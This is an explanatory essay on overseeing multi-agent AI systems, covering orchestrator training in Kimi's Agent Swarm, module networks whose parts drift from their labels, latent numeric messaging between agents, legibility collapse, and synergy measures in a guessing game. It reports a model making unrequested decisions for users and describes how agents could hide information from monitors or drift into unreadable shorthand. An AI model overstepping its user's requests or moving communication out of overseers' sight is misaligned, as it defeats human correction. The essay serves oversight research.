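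The orchestrator's record is also incomplete, because it contains each subagent's final message but not the work behind it. If a subagent left a footnote out of that message, neither the orchestrator nor an overseer reading the record would see it. The overseer would have to check a sample of the subagents' full logs to find out how often a summary omits something that matters elsewhere.

### Decisions without a written rule

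A larger problem is that reading the orchestrator's decisions doesn't reveal why it made them. Moonshot's written instructions are vaguer than the numerical guidance in Anthropic's research system. Moonshot uses the system prompt to ask the orchestrator to complete tasks with the "highest efficiency", and a tool description to encourage it to launch several agents at once whenever possible. Neither specifies whether a task needs three subagents or 100, so the orchestrator has to rely mostly on what it learned in training.

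Written rules can still have some influence. In an example in the *Kimi K2.5* report, a user asks for a web page about 32 recordings of a video game, totaling about 40 gigabytes. The orchestrator's reasoning cites a line in a project file that recommends parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more. An overseer could delete that line and rerun the task to see whether the rule caused the decision.

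Decisions about when to stop are harder to trace to a rule or a specific reward. In the survey, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The surveyed systems run until they reach a fixed limit or an outside check confirms the answer. The Kimi orchestrator probably still learns something about stopping, because stopping too soon lowers its success and continuing too long uses up critical steps. An overseer can see when it stopped but has to run experiments to learn why.

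A later Kimi model shows that developers can discover unwanted habits only by watching what a trained model does. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it encounters a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm limits to write them into the prompt. The warning concerns K3 in general, but an orchestrator with the same habit could pass its unexpected decisions on to hundreds of subagents.

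### Judging a decision by its result

If nobody can read the orchestrator's rule, an overseer might try to judge its decisions by their results. Zhang gives two informal arguments for why this is difficult.

One difficulty is that simple training methods give every decision in a run the same credit. If attempts at a task score 0.6 on average and one attempt scores 1, each decision in that attempt receives a credit of +0.4, even if it was useless. The longer the run, the harder it is to distinguish one decision's contribution from noise. A single message pointing out that a plan will fail might rescue a run of 1,500 steps, yet receive no more credit than routine messages.

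Freezing the subagents makes this problem smaller. In its BrowseComp tests, Moonshot limited the orchestrator to 15 steps and each subagent to 100. If training used similar limits, it would have to divide credit among at most 15 orchestrator steps, however many steps the subagents took. This is a strong argument for Moonshot's design, though training would still have to work out which of the orchestrator's steps deserved the credit.

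Zhang's other argument concerns the decision to create a subagent. The value of that decision is

E[R | G, create] − E[R | G, do not create]

where R is the final reward, G is everything that has happened in the run so far, and E is the average over possible continuations. A run shows what happened after one choice and contains nothing about the other.

Collecting more runs does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the orchestrator works alone on 100 easy tasks and gets 80 right, then creates subagents for 100 hard tasks and gets 50 right. Working alone, it may have gotten only 20 of the hard tasks right, or as many as 60. The traces are consistent with both, because the orchestrator never tried a hard task alone. An overseer comparing only the two success rates might conclude that subagents do harm, even if the gap came from the difficulty of the tasks.

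Zhang acknowledges that the value can be estimated if both choices occur often enough from the same point, or if the analyst makes further assumptions. Kimi's training partly meets the first condition. Kimi makes several attempts at each problem, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average. Every attempt starts from the same point, so if some create subagents immediately and others don't, comparing their rewards gives information about that first decision. By the tenth step, the attempts probably no longer share the same history. Once the orchestrator always creates subagents for a certain kind of task, there are no attempts without subagents to compare.

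An overseer who can rerun the system can supply the missing cases by saving its state just before the decision, disabling the tool that creates subagents, and letting the run continue. They would need to repeat this many times, both with and without the tool, because a language model's output varies between runs. This would take a lot of compute for a run with hundreds of steps, so it suits a few important decisions better than routine monitoring.

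### Newer releases and other trained orchestrators

Moonshot's announcement of K2.6 describes a larger swarm but no change in how the company trains it. The orchestrator can now reassign a task or create new subtasks when an agent fails or stalls. In an experimental feature called Claw Groups, users can add their own agents for it to manage, and people can take part too. The added agents may run on any model and keep their own memories. Moonshot cannot keep them frozen, and their owners may update them at any time, so a month-old test may not show how the group behaves now.

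According to its help page, Agent Swarm now runs on K3 and still uses a design in which only the orchestrator learns. This is weak evidence about how Moonshot trained K3, because the page opens with almost the same text as the earlier *K2.6 Agent Swarm* page, and the company may have kept the old description. The K3 launch post does not discuss how the swarm was trained, but it reports that K3 scored 90.4% on BrowseComp as a single agent, without discarding any of its history. K2.6's swarm scored 86.3%. K3 is a much larger model with a longer working memory, and a K3 swarm might do better. But if a single agent can score this high, speed becomes the main reason to divide this kind of work.

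According to Zhang, training only the orchestrator takes the fewest resources and is the most common approach in practice. Puppeteer, an academic system, also keeps its subagents frozen, but it trains a second model to estimate how well the orchestrator is doing. The overseer therefore has another learned part to understand.

The main drawback of frozen subagents is that they cannot improve. An orchestrator can learn to give a weak summariser easier tasks, but it can't teach the summariser to notice footnotes. Some newer systems therefore train more of the team. WideSeek-R1, one of the systems in Zhang's survey, trains a lead agent and its parallel subagents together. *s$^3$* (2026) trains teams of four small models and measures success for the team as a whole. This can improve every member, but an overseer can no longer assume that a subagent will behave as it did before training.

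## Modules trained together, whose labels and messages stop being readable

In joint training, developers train several components together on their combined output, and a component's name may stop describing what it does. Researchers measured this in neural module networks, a design from 2016 that answers questions about pictures or text by running a chain of small trained modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "count".

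### Modules that stopped matching their names

A neural module network first turns a question into a short program. For "How many black dogs are there?", the program is count(filter[black](find[dogs])). The find module should mark every dog, filter should keep the black ones, and count should give their number. The design was attractive because the program lists the steps and an overseer can look at the output of each, which is also why orchestrated systems are attractive now.

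Developers usually trained all the modules together and scored only the final answer. Suppose a picture contains three dogs, two of them black. At least three divisions of the work lead to the right answer:

| Division of the work | Find | Filter | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| As labelled | Marks three dogs | Keeps the two black ones | Answers 2 |
| Find also filters | Marks the two black dogs | Passes both on | Answers 2 |
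| Count does everything | Marks areas at random | Passes them on | Looks at the picture and answers 2 |

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested which of these happens. In the main test, the network saw two photographs and a sentence, and had to judge whether the sentence was true. An object detector drew boxes around possible objects, and each module gave every box a probability of belonging in its output. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have picked. The researchers supplied correct programs, so any mismatch with the experts' boxes came from the modules.

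They scored the match from 0 to 1 with F1, which is high only if a module picks most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The detector's errors capped the score at 0.89. With a flexible count module, the network was right 71.2% of the time, close to the 71.7% of a model with no modules, but its F1 was only 0.11. In one example, the find module gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, and the count module still produced the correct number, three.

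The flexible count module received the picture's features, so it could do the other modules' work. Subramanian and colleagues tried simpler count modules that received only the boxes and their probabilities. They also tried giving each module only its own part of the sentence, and pre-training the find and filter modules on pictures with labelled objects.

| Version | Accuracy | Match with labels (F1) |
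|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count learns to ignore overlapping and doubtful boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with the rest of the sentence hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with pre-training instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Hiding the rest of the sentence helped because a language model's internal representation of a word also carries information about the words around it. In one case, the find module should have marked the llamas in an image but marked none, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. It found them when the other words were hidden.

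The best version lost 2.5 points of accuracy and still reached only about half the possible score. Most of the gain was in the two modules that received pre-training, so an overseer could not assume that the repair had spread to every module. The score for find rose from 0.12 to 0.52 and the score for filter from 0.20 to 0.41, while the score for relocate, a module often used for small details such as a tongue, fell from 0.27 to 0.21.

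In a second test, on questions about passages of text, training some modules on their intermediate outputs reduced the mismatch between modules and their labels from 11.2 to 6.5 (on a different scale, where lower is better), and performance rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The extra training also helped the network with unfamiliar questions. When the researchers trained it on questions about maximums and tested it on minimums, its score was 78.3 with the extra training and 32.3 without. The picture networks showed no such benefit, and the least faithful one tended to do best on new kinds of questions.

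The text network could also include a module that answered the question directly, without the other steps. Removing it improved the match with the labels but lowered performance by 2.7 points. A capable orchestrator resembles that module, because it can often answer the whole question itself, whatever its subagents report.

### Whether modules specialise on their own

Specialisation is efficient, so modules might divide the work cleanly without being made to. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested this by training about 20,000 small models on artificial tasks. Each task had between two and 32 rules, such as different ways of weighting and adding two numbers, and every example was labelled with the rule that applied. The modular networks had as many modules as the task had rules, so ideally each module would handle a different rule.

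Networks that the researchers forced into this arrangement usually performed best. When training on the final error decided which modules to use, the modular networks were only slightly better than a single undivided one. Some modules were hardly ever active and others covered several rules. Mittal and colleagues measured the worst case as

collapse = 1 − R × p

where R is the number of modules and p is the least-used module's share of the work. With four modules, equal use gives 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and a module that never runs gives 1. Collapse grew worse as the number of rules increased. It persisted even in networks where the choice of module could depend only on the stated rule.

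In the picture task, readable modules reduced accuracy, so training tended to move away from them. Here a clean division would have improved performance, especially with many rules, but training still failed to find it. Pressure to perform well therefore can't be relied on to produce readable parts, even where they are the better design. Agents built on language models may do better than these small networks because they start with written roles and the ability to carry them out. But the trend is a warning for systems with dozens of jointly trained roles.

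### How the function moves while the label stays

Suppose developers train the summariser in the rent example together with a model that does the calculations. Call the summariser f and the calculator g, so that for a document x the answer is g(f(x)). Now let h be any way of recoding the summariser's message that can be undone. If the summariser sends h(f(x)) and the calculator first undoes h, the answer is the same:

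g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The reward depends only on the answer, so it is the same for both pairs and gives training no reason to prefer the readable one. The work itself can also move from one component to the other:

1. At first, the summariser sends four figures (rents of 800 and 1,200, wages of 2,000 and 2,600) and the calculator works out the growth rates.
2. In some runs, the summariser happens to work out the rates itself and sends "50% and 30%", which the calculator copies. The answer is right, so training strengthens both habits.
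3. The calculator now gets less practice at calculating and may become worse at it. That makes it more useful for the summariser to do the sums.
4. Training changes the models' parameters but not their names, so the trace still lists a summariser and a calculator.

A charge for long messages would speed this up, because two figures are cheaper to send than four.

The change also makes it less reliable to find faults by replacing one component at a time with a copy known to work, a method that doesn't require reading messages. A replacement summariser that does its labelled job would send four figures to a calculator that has learned to copy. The answer would get worse, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the new summariser was faulty.

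### Why developers keep training parts together

Freezing the subagents, as Moonshot does when training Kimi's Agent Swarm, would prevent this drift, but an October 2026 experiment suggests it would also reduce performance. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built teams of three agents with no orchestrator. The agents bid for each turn, and the highest bidder acts.

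The bids also divide the credit for a reward. An agent that wins with a bid of b keeps a share 1 − b of the value that reaches it and passes the rest to the agent that acted before it. Suppose three agents, Logger, Miner and Smith, act in that order with bids of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and the run ends with a reward of 10. Smith keeps 2 and passes back 8. Miner keeps 4.8 and passes back 3.2. Logger keeps 1.6, and the method discards the remaining 1.6. A high bid therefore makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it with a smaller share of the credit.

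To train the bidding, the researchers return to a turn that two agents bid for, lower the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts, and play out the rest of the run. The original winner then learns to favour whichever of its two bids led to the better result. An orchestrator's decisions are hard to judge from ordinary runs because those runs don't show what would have happened if the other agent had acted, and the replay provides that comparison.

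Xu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. Logger, Miner and Smith had to gather materials and make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. In a navigation task, Turner, Mover and Stopper guided a simulated robot. In a research task, Searcher, Opener and Finder answered questions from a collection of documents. On new examples of all three tasks, the teams beat a single model trained with reinforcement learning, by 41.5 to 20.3 in Minecraft, 1.23 to 0.52 in navigation, and 21% to 9% in research.

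The researchers then separated the two skills in Minecraft by combining agents from before and after this training. (The "before" agents had already learned from demonstrations of their roles.)

| | Acting before training | Acting after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidding before training** | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| **Bidding after training** | 21.5 | 41.5 |

Training only the bidding adds 6.1 points, and training only the acting adds 11.8. Training both together adds 26.1, 8.2 more than the sum of the separate gains. Each figure has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so the extra 8.2 points could be due to chance. The total gain is too large to dismiss as chance, and it gives developers a strong incentive to train the parts and their coordination together.

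The trained agents also did much worse under other forms of coordination. When three alternatives each replaced the learned bidding, and the agents' trained way of acting was kept, scores fell to between 20.9 and 25.4. Those methods may simply be worse, but the agents had also learned to act in situations that their own bidding created. Testing them under another form of coordination would therefore not reliably show how they behave in their own team.

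The division of turns changed during training. By the 120th decision in a Minecraft run, Logger's share had fallen from about 80% to 45%, while Miner's had risen from about 10% to 40%. The agents seem to have come to match their labels more closely, since making a pickaxe requires wood first and ore later, but Xu and colleagues report only which agent acted, not whether each still did the job its name describes. An overseer could check by counting how many of Logger's instructions concern wood. In navigation, the labels are more reliable because each agent has its own set of permitted actions, so Turner cannot move the robot forward however training changes it.

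The system has no orchestrator to inspect, and its coordination rule is spread across three sets of parameters. The overseer can log every bid and see that Smith bid 0.8 and Miner bid 0.2, but can't tell why from those numbers.

### Messages made of numbers

The agents' roles can drift even when they write to each other in English. Since late 2025, several groups have developed systems in which most agents write no text. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called LatentMAS.

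At each step, a language model normally turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a token (a word or part of a word) and reads that token back as input. In LatentMAS, the model skips the token and feeds an adjusted version of the numbers back in. After up to 80 such steps, it passes the next agent its working memory (the key-value cache), which holds the intermediate results for everything the model has read or generated so far. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic and a refiner work this way in sequence, and only the last agent, the solver, writes text. The method requires no extra training.

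Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS achieved up to 14.6% higher accuracy than the systems they compared it with, which included single models and teams that communicate in text. The savings in time and tokens are a stronger reason to adopt it than its accuracy. Compared with the text-based teams, it produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Its accuracy gain over text-based teams working in sequence averaged only 2.8%, and on one set of easy science questions a mid-sized model scored lower with LatentMAS than with text, at 98.8% against 99.1%.

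This makes oversight much harder. If the rent assistant worked like this, the trace would contain the user's question, some very large tables of numbers and "Yes, rents rose faster than wages". An overseer couldn't tell whether the footnote had reached the final agent. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues more generally that a shared language lets bystanders follow an exchange, and that agents give this up when they switch to internal states.

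Some designs keep a clearer record of which agent contributed what. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a setting in which each agent's memory is added to the end of the previous one's, so an overseer could at least tell which part came from which agent. *LatCom* (2026) instead compresses several agents' states together into a fixed number of slots, partly to remove what they have in common. It scores slightly higher than LatentMAS on average and runs more efficiently, but a slot may mix contributions from several agents, which would make it harder to trace an error to its sender.

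### Testing a message without reading it

An overseer can still experiment on messages that nobody can read. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiving agent a message from a different question and measured how much worse it did. If the agent uses question-specific information in the message, the swap should make its performance worse.

On standard benchmarks, replacing a question's message with one from another question hardly changed accuracy. One model scored 93.68% on school mathematics problems with either message. On medical questions, replacing the message with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's message lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from getting a normal-looking message, whatever the message was about.

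The result was very different when only the sender knew the relevant facts. The researchers invented pairs of meaningless words, showed them to the sender, and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. With the right message, the same model answered every question correctly. With a message containing irrelevant facts, it scored about 24%, close to chance. When it was given the message for a different question, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that message.

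Cheng and colleagues found that two other released systems conveyed much less under the same test. One had a small effect of about nine points, and the other had no detectable effect.

Without decoding an unreadable channel, an overseer can therefore learn whether it carries information that affects the answer, but not what that information is. The results also weaken the case for giving up text. When the receiver can solve the problem alone, the content of the message adds little accuracy, and the remaining benefit is speed. The channel matters most when the sender has private information, which is also when being able to read it matters most.

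### Shorthand, and whether fixed interfaces prevent it

Text can become unreadable too. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted models that handle images and text to communicate efficiently. The models developed variants of language that other models often understood better than people did.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that such changes could lead to "legibility collapse". Agents that keep whatever shorthand works may gradually move away from ordinary language, even if they aren't trying to avoid oversight. The report treats this mainly as a future risk for agents on the open internet, where nobody has the authority to require readable messages. But it also notes that the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's published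 account of testing the model, discusses a tendency towards illegible reasoning after training for performance.

Developers can control the interface by requiring agents to send each message as a form with named fields. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. If the request is free text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the request is a form, the agent sees that the airport and cabin fields are empty and asks about them. A field for "changes of definition" might also have preserved the footnote in the rent example.

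A form fixes the layout of a message but not its meaning. A field's name is also a label, and after joint training the field's contents may no longer match it, as happened with the module labelled "find". If training rewards only the answer, the summariser may learn to write "none" under "changes of definition" every time. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that agents from different organisations may use the same field, such as "deadline", in different senses.

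Translation is another option. A separate model can paraphrase every message before passing it on, which should remove many hidden signals that depend on exact wording, though not all. Paraphrasing could also serve as a test: if the team does much worse with messages that mean the same in plain English, the originals were probably carrying something else. Agents that work in internal states could add a readable explanation for the overseer, but Reid and colleagues warn that it may not match the reasoning behind the message. It would also have to leave a lot out. Zou and colleagues estimate that one step of a mid-sized model's internal reasoning could hold as much as about 377 tokens of text. (None of these measures would affect agents that coordinate without messages.)

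The LatentMAS figures are the clearest evidence that staying with text is less efficient. They imply that text-based teams produce about three to six times as many output tokens as LatentMAS and take about four times as long. That could matter a great deal to a company running thousands of agents but very little to one checking a few drug trials. Making modules' names more accurate reduced performance with some methods but not others. The most faithful picture network lost 2.5 points of accuracy, and the text network lost 2.7 points of performance without its direct-answer module, but training the text modules on their intermediate outputs did not reduce performance.

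Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep the scores of legibility monitors out of training, because agents rewarded for readability might learn to satisfy the monitor while hiding what they are doing. The training that improved the find and filter modules avoided much of this danger by comparing their outputs with the actual positions of objects, not with a judge's impression of whether they looked sensible. That training depended on an existing collection of labelled pictures, and no such collection exists for a role that an orchestrator invents in the middle of a run.

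## A guessing game that tests whether a group of models acts as one unit

Agents can coordinate without exchanging any messages, which leaves an overseer no channel to read or tamper with. Riedl (2025) studied such a case in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After every round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are in the group. There is no orchestrator, so the coordination layer consists of the prompt and this feedback.

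Riedl (2026) gives an example on a web page about the paper. If the target is 55 and ten agents each guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low. If they all move to 6, the sum is 60, which is too high, and a group of identical agents can alternate between the two guesses indefinitely. The group succeeds if five agents guess 5 and five guess 6, so the agents have to behave differently from one another even though they all receive the same feedback.

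People can coordinate in this game. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced it with 106 students in groups of two to 17. With "too high" or "too low" feedback, groups of two or three needed an average of 6.8 rounds, and groups of ten or more needed 12. Large groups finished faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted to feedback. Many members of large groups said afterwards that they had stopped changing their guesses when the group was near the target because they assumed someone else would adjust.

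Riedl began with 7,150 games played by groups of three to 15 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each added member lowered the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were roughly 37% of those for a group of three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness probably helps because it makes otherwise identical agents differ.

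The main experiment had 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the prompt explained the game and told each agent to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition added an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and also told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them, which psychologists call theory of mind reasoning. All three prompts recommended the midpoint strategy, which fails if every agent follows it identically, so any useful differences between agents had to come from the personas, the reasoning or chance.

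### Information that no part has alone

Riedl tests for synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry together and none carries alone. Suppose each of the two rent figures in the research assistant's answer, for 2015 and 2025, is equally likely to cover all tenancies or only new lettings, independently of the other. The comparison is sound only if the two definitions match. Someone who knows just one of the definitions still has a 50% chance of guessing whether they match, while someone who knows both can be certain.

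This is the exclusive-or function, Y = X₁ ⊕ X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are fair bits (0 or 1 with equal probability) and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Mutual information, I(A; B), is the average amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. Here

I(X₁; Y) = 0, I(X₂; Y) = 0, and I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1

and the whole bit is synergy.

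Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used this example to introduce partial information decomposition. With two sources, it has four terms:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, as when both are copies of Y, while unique information is available from only one. An overseer who studies the sources separately can find the redundant term and the two unique terms, but not the fourth term.

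### Comparing the whole with its parts

The full decomposition has too many terms to calculate for ten agents, so Riedl uses shortcuts. One comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, and subtracts what the parts predict separately from what the whole predicts:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group's error in round t (the sum of the guesses minus the target), and Vₜ₊₁ is its error in the next round. Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in round t minus an equal share of the target (5.5 if the target is 55). Σₖ sums the second term over all ten agents. A positive S indicates that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do when taken one at a time. The games are short and provide little data, so Riedl reduced each variable to two values, high and low.

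A negative S is harder to interpret, because a large group can score below zero even if it has synergy. In a group of ten identical agents whose guesses alternate between 5 and 6, the current error predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. But each agent's guess predicts it equally well, so the formula subtracts the same bit ten times and S = 1 − 10 = −9. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back the information that parts share. In this example, the first step of the correction adds nine bits and brings the score to zero.

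Riedl's three-agent test asks whether a third agent adds anything to the best pair:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − max(Iᵢⱼ, Iᵢₖ, Iⱼₖ)

Here i, j and k are three different agents. I₃ measures how well their guesses together predict the group's next error, and Iᵢⱼ measures how well agents i and j predict it without k. If the next error depended on whether an odd number of the three had guessed high, no pair would predict anything, and G₃ would be 1 bit. If one agent's guess were enough to predict the error, I₃ would be 1 bit and G₃ would be zero. Riedl calculates I₃ and G₃ for all 120 possible trios in a group and takes the median of each. A further test measures synergy within pairs by how well two agents' current guesses jointly predict both agents' next guesses.

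### Stable roles or mere timing

Small samples tend to show some mutual information even where none exists. Riedl therefore compares each score with the scores of shuffled versions of the same game.

One shuffle exchanges the guesses within each round among the agents. This preserves the group's sum, but no agent keeps a consistent role. The other shuffle leaves each guess with its agent and disrupts the timing. The paper's appendix describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents together, while the main text describes shifts that also break the alignment between agents. Suppose one agent usually guesses high and another usually guesses low. Exchanging their guesses destroys that pattern, but reordering the rounds does not. If the agents take turns guessing high, the order matters too.

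Riedl found a significant G₃ in more groups when comparing them with the time-shuffled games than with the identity-shuffled ones. Riedl concludes that the synergy depends on identities that persist over time, but the result could also mean that timing matters more than who holds which role.

Neither shuffle would detect a perfectly fixed role, because a guess that never changes carries no information in this mathematical sense. A separate regression covers that case and gives better evidence of stable roles. It tests whether some agents guess consistently higher than others or change their guesses at different rates. It found differences between agents in many groups, more often when agents had personas and most often when they also considered what others might do.

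### Results by condition

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that S exceeds the shuffled baseline (p-value) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy within pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Prediction of the next error by three agents (I₃) | Lower | Lower | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Groups with detectable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

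A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Judged by their p-values, all three conditions show synergy on the whole-minus-parts test. The theory-of-mind condition has the weakest evidence for it and the fewest groups with significant synergy within pairs. Its G₃ is also lower than in the plain condition (p = 0.036). It stands out for its higher I₃, which means that its agents' guesses are more closely related to the group's next error. Riedl interprets this as distinct roles that serve a shared target. Riedl's web page describes both the whole-minus-parts score and the pair score as significantly elevated in this condition, which does not match the figures in the paper.

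The tests detect synergy much better across hundreds of groups than in any one group. Only 3.5% of groups had a significant S on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence comes from pooling all 600. More groups were significant on the other tests, with 32% for pairs and 20% for G₃.

The ranking of conditions also depends on the method. Riedl repeated the pair test with three values per variable instead of two. When Riedl removed steady trends over time, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones that failed (p = 0.99). When Riedl instead removed the behaviour expected of agents that search independently, these groups were the only ones that passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second version stricter, but the conclusion is not secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

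Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). That fits the game, in which agents need to aim for the same total while making different guesses. The estimated effect of theory-of-mind prompts on success through synergy was just short of significant (p = 0.053).

### Models that did not show the effect

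Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table gives the success rates and whether each pooled test was significant.

| Model | Success: plain / persona / theory of mind | S | I₃ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% / 71% / 58% | Yes | No | Yes |

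The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed most clearly. Most of its groups got stuck alternating between too high and too low. Their guesses predicted the next error well because the swings were regular, but a third agent added nothing to the prediction. Telling the agents to think about others made these groups less successful. Gemini failed the pooled whole-minus-parts test, though a different test of the same score was significant in two of its three conditions.

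Qwen3 agents had a different problem, which was that they could not settle on a guess. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high, conclude that no whole number could be right, and reread the instructions repeatedly, even though it often recognised that other agents' guesses might be changing. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered more than once. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often newer models coordinate this way.

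### What separate logs leave out

Suppose ten agents reach a total of 55, with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6. Each agent's log contains its instructions, its past guesses, the feedback and a reasonable next guess. An overseer could read all ten logs one at a time and find nothing unusual. The overseer would see the division of labour only by comparing the agents' guesses, since an agent's 6 is useful only because enough others chose 5.

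The agents' written reasoning gives limited evidence of coordination. In the theory-of-mind condition, one agent wrote that clever companions would "flank" its guess with 8 and 10. This suggests that it took the others into account, but doesn't show that they did what it expected. Llama 3.1 8B received the same theory-of-mind instruction but coordinated badly.

Statistics on the outputs can reveal structure that each model's separate log leaves out. They require no access to the models' parameters and would also work on agents whose messages are unreadable. But the overseer has to choose a group outcome to predict and collect data from many rounds, usually from many groups. A positive score shows only that the outputs are jointly informative. To learn which models compensate for which others, the overseer has to look at the guesses.

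Replacing components one at a time to find a fault can mislead an overseer here, as it can after joint training. If a new agent replaces one that was guessing 6 and starts by guessing 5, the group's sum falls to 54, even though the new agent is just as capable.

Every agent in the experiment receives the same single bit of feedback each round, yet some groups still develop differentiated behaviour. Restricting messages to short summaries would therefore not guarantee that components act independently.

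### Synergy without a goal

Rosas and colleagues applied the whole-minus-parts formula to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells, called particles, keep their form as they move across the grid. The score was 0.58, meaning that the types of particle present at the start predicted the types at the end better than the individual cells did. A simulated flock of ten birds also had a positive score when the birds moderately avoided one another. Neither system would change its rules if the consequences of its behaviour changed, so by Kenton and colleagues' causal test neither is an agent.

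A group can also share a goal and have no synergy. The ten identical agents that swing between 5 and 6 are all trying to reach the target, and their score is −9. High synergy in an orchestrated system is therefore a reason to examine the components together, but it doesn't identify what they are trying to achieve. In Riedl's game, the goal was in the prompt from the start. (Whether a group with such structure counts as an agent in its own right is a further philosophical question.)

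The game is also far simpler than most work that companies give to agents, with one task, one number per turn and no tools. Riedl does not claim that the groups beat a single agent, and they would be unlikely to. According to Roberts and Goldstone, a perfect searcher working alone needs an average of 4.64 rounds to find a number between 51 and 100. The game makes this easy search hard by dividing it among people or models who cannot talk to each other. That is useful for observing complementary roles, but the results are poor evidence that such roles are useful elsewhere.

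### The dispute over measurement

Accounts of multi-agent systems often use the word "emergence", usually without defining it. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They want to apply this standard to parts of a single model, groups of agents, and people working with AI. They argue that without a shared criterion, researchers cannot compare claims of emergence or properly disagree about them.

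Mathematicians have not agreed on how to measure synergy. Suppose an error reaches the research assistant's user only if the summariser drops a footnote and the checker fails to open the report. The two events are independent, and each happens half the time. Knowing whether each one happened provides 0.81 bits of information about whether the error gets through. A common definition treats redundancy as the information that the less informative event provides, which makes 0.5 of those bits synergy. Another method in Riedl and Rosas's paper counts only the information about the outcome that someone could disclose without revealing anything about either event alone, and gives 0.31 bits.

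With three or more sources, the original scheme can contradict itself. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes two independent fair bits and a third that is their exclusive-or. Together they contain only two bits of information, because any two determine the third, but the scheme's rules produce three separate one-bit pieces. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three other properties, each a natural extension of ordinary information theory, cannot all hold even with two sources. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose and advise researchers to report results under at least two. The whole-minus-parts formula avoids this problem because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

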